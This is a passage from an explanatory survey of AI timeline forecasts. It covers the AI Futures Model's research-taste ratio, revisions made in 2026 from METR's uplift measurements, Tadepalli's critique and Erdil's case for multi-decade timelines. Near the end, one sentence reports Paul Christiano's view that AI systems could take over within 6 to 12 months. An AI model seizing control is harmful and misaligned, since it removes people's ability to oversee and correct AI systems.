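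The forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. If AI outperforms people on tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, so the model's builders expect each doubling to be easier than the one before. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicts an automated coder in 2029, or in 2034 if he assumes steady exponential growth instead.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also extends METR's trend, but its key parameter is the link between compute and algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Model includes slower compute growth too, but in that model AI's work on research can speed the trend up.

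The transition begins after the automated coder. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make all human researchers at the company unnecessary. To reach it, AI also needs the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results, called "research taste" in the model. The last milestone is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

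How long this takes depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters express the balance as a ratio, *b*, which compares each doubling of AI's effect on research speed with the doubling before it. If *b* is below 1, every doubling takes less time than the last. As an invented example, suppose that the first doubling takes three months and ten are needed:

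| *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% shorter | 10 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 20% longer | 6.5 years |

The 0.7 comes from the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, and 1.2 is the median in the new one. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 0.7 or less in 17%. These ratios reflect only improvements in research taste. Extra compute and better coding also speed up the transition in the full model, so it is faster than *b* alone implies.

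The forecasters estimate *b* from three quantities: how much more the best researchers achieve per experiment than average ones, how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody had a direct record of AI's research taste to extrapolate, so for the second quantity they looked at how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of hardware research and chip production.

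The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore explains the transition in more detail than Davidson's does, and its inputs are closer to what developers can observe. The shape of the transition is still uncertain, because some plausible values of *b* produce acceleration and others produce slowdown.

### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasters revised their dates several times in the following year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The time-horizon measurements became less reliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year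 of progress at the recent pace.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, doubling the excess every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

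log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The weak point is the current uplift. An experiment by METR found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

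The group's predicted dates had so far been too early. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of theirs. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.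 They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These dates come from several methods. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May makes that forecast later.

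Keeping only the simulations that match an observation is a reasonable way to learn from it if the model's structure is right. But the model assigned this result a probability of less than 4%, which is also a reason to doubt its structure, and all the filtered simulations share that structure. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their other methods support a date in 2027 or 2028 for automated AI research, although several depend on the same uplift estimates.

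In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research has accelerated but questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI's own work. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic's experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

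The reported uplifts also have implausible implications. A sevenfold speed-up of each researcher's work, which Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's result, would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress. This probably understates the total benefit of AI because the comparison is with an older model, not with having no AI. Tadepalli also thinks the true figure is somewhat higher, but well below what Lifland and colleagues assume.

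Tadepalli also objects that METR measured progress in AI research, which does not show how quickly automated researchers could produce AI that does all other expert work. That last step of the transition may require data from fields where feedback is slow or hard to judge. The AI Futures Model's developers call their own translation from research ability to general ability very rough. The new evidence therefore reduces uncertainty about when AI research will be automated more than about how long the whole transition will take.

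Other forecasters also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### Erdil's case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) extrapolates revenue instead of the relationship between compute and ability. He forecasts when AI will automate all remote work, which he estimates would be worth about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but Erdil expects growth to slow, as the internet industry's did after 2000. He gives a 30% chance of full automation within ten years, and his median is about 20 years away.

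In Erdil's preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling of revenue, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Suppose full automation requires seven more doublings of revenue and the next one takes a year. Full automation is then seven years away without a slowdown and about 26 years away with it. This ratio plays the same role for revenue as *b* does for research in the AI Futures Model. Erdil bases the 30% figure on a general expectation that fast growth slows down and on Nvidia's recent results. He points out that other rates of slowdown would also give later dates than the simple extrapolation.

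Revenue growth did not slow much in the first year after he wrote. He put the whole AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined annual rate of $100 billion. That weakens the case for an early slowdown, but most of the doublings are still to come.

Erdil also argues against expecting AI research to accelerate dramatically on its own. He thinks researchers' jobs are messier than the tasks in coding tests, and that the need for experiments and real-world data would limit even a huge number of automated researchers. He gives about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He finds a broader acceleration quite plausible, but only after AI has automated much of the economy. METR's finding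 counts against the first part of this argument, since AI seems to have sped up research well before automating most other work. But a doubling of the pace is still far from a tenfold increase, and it fits Erdil's view of the bottleneck if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute.

To estimate the date, Erdil again compares AI with the human brain. He expects AI to need at least as much computation to *run* as the brains of the people it replaces, because it learns less efficiently from experience and because agents that reason at length use a lot of compute. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all human brains together perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Erdil calculates that 20 years from now, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times that much computation if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate.

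That milestone could come much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute was 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s at the end of 2025, which is about a five-hundredth of the total for human brains. If that stock kept tripling every year, as it roughly did in 2025, it would match all human brains in 2031. If it grew only as fast as chips improve, about 30% a year, it would do so around 2049.
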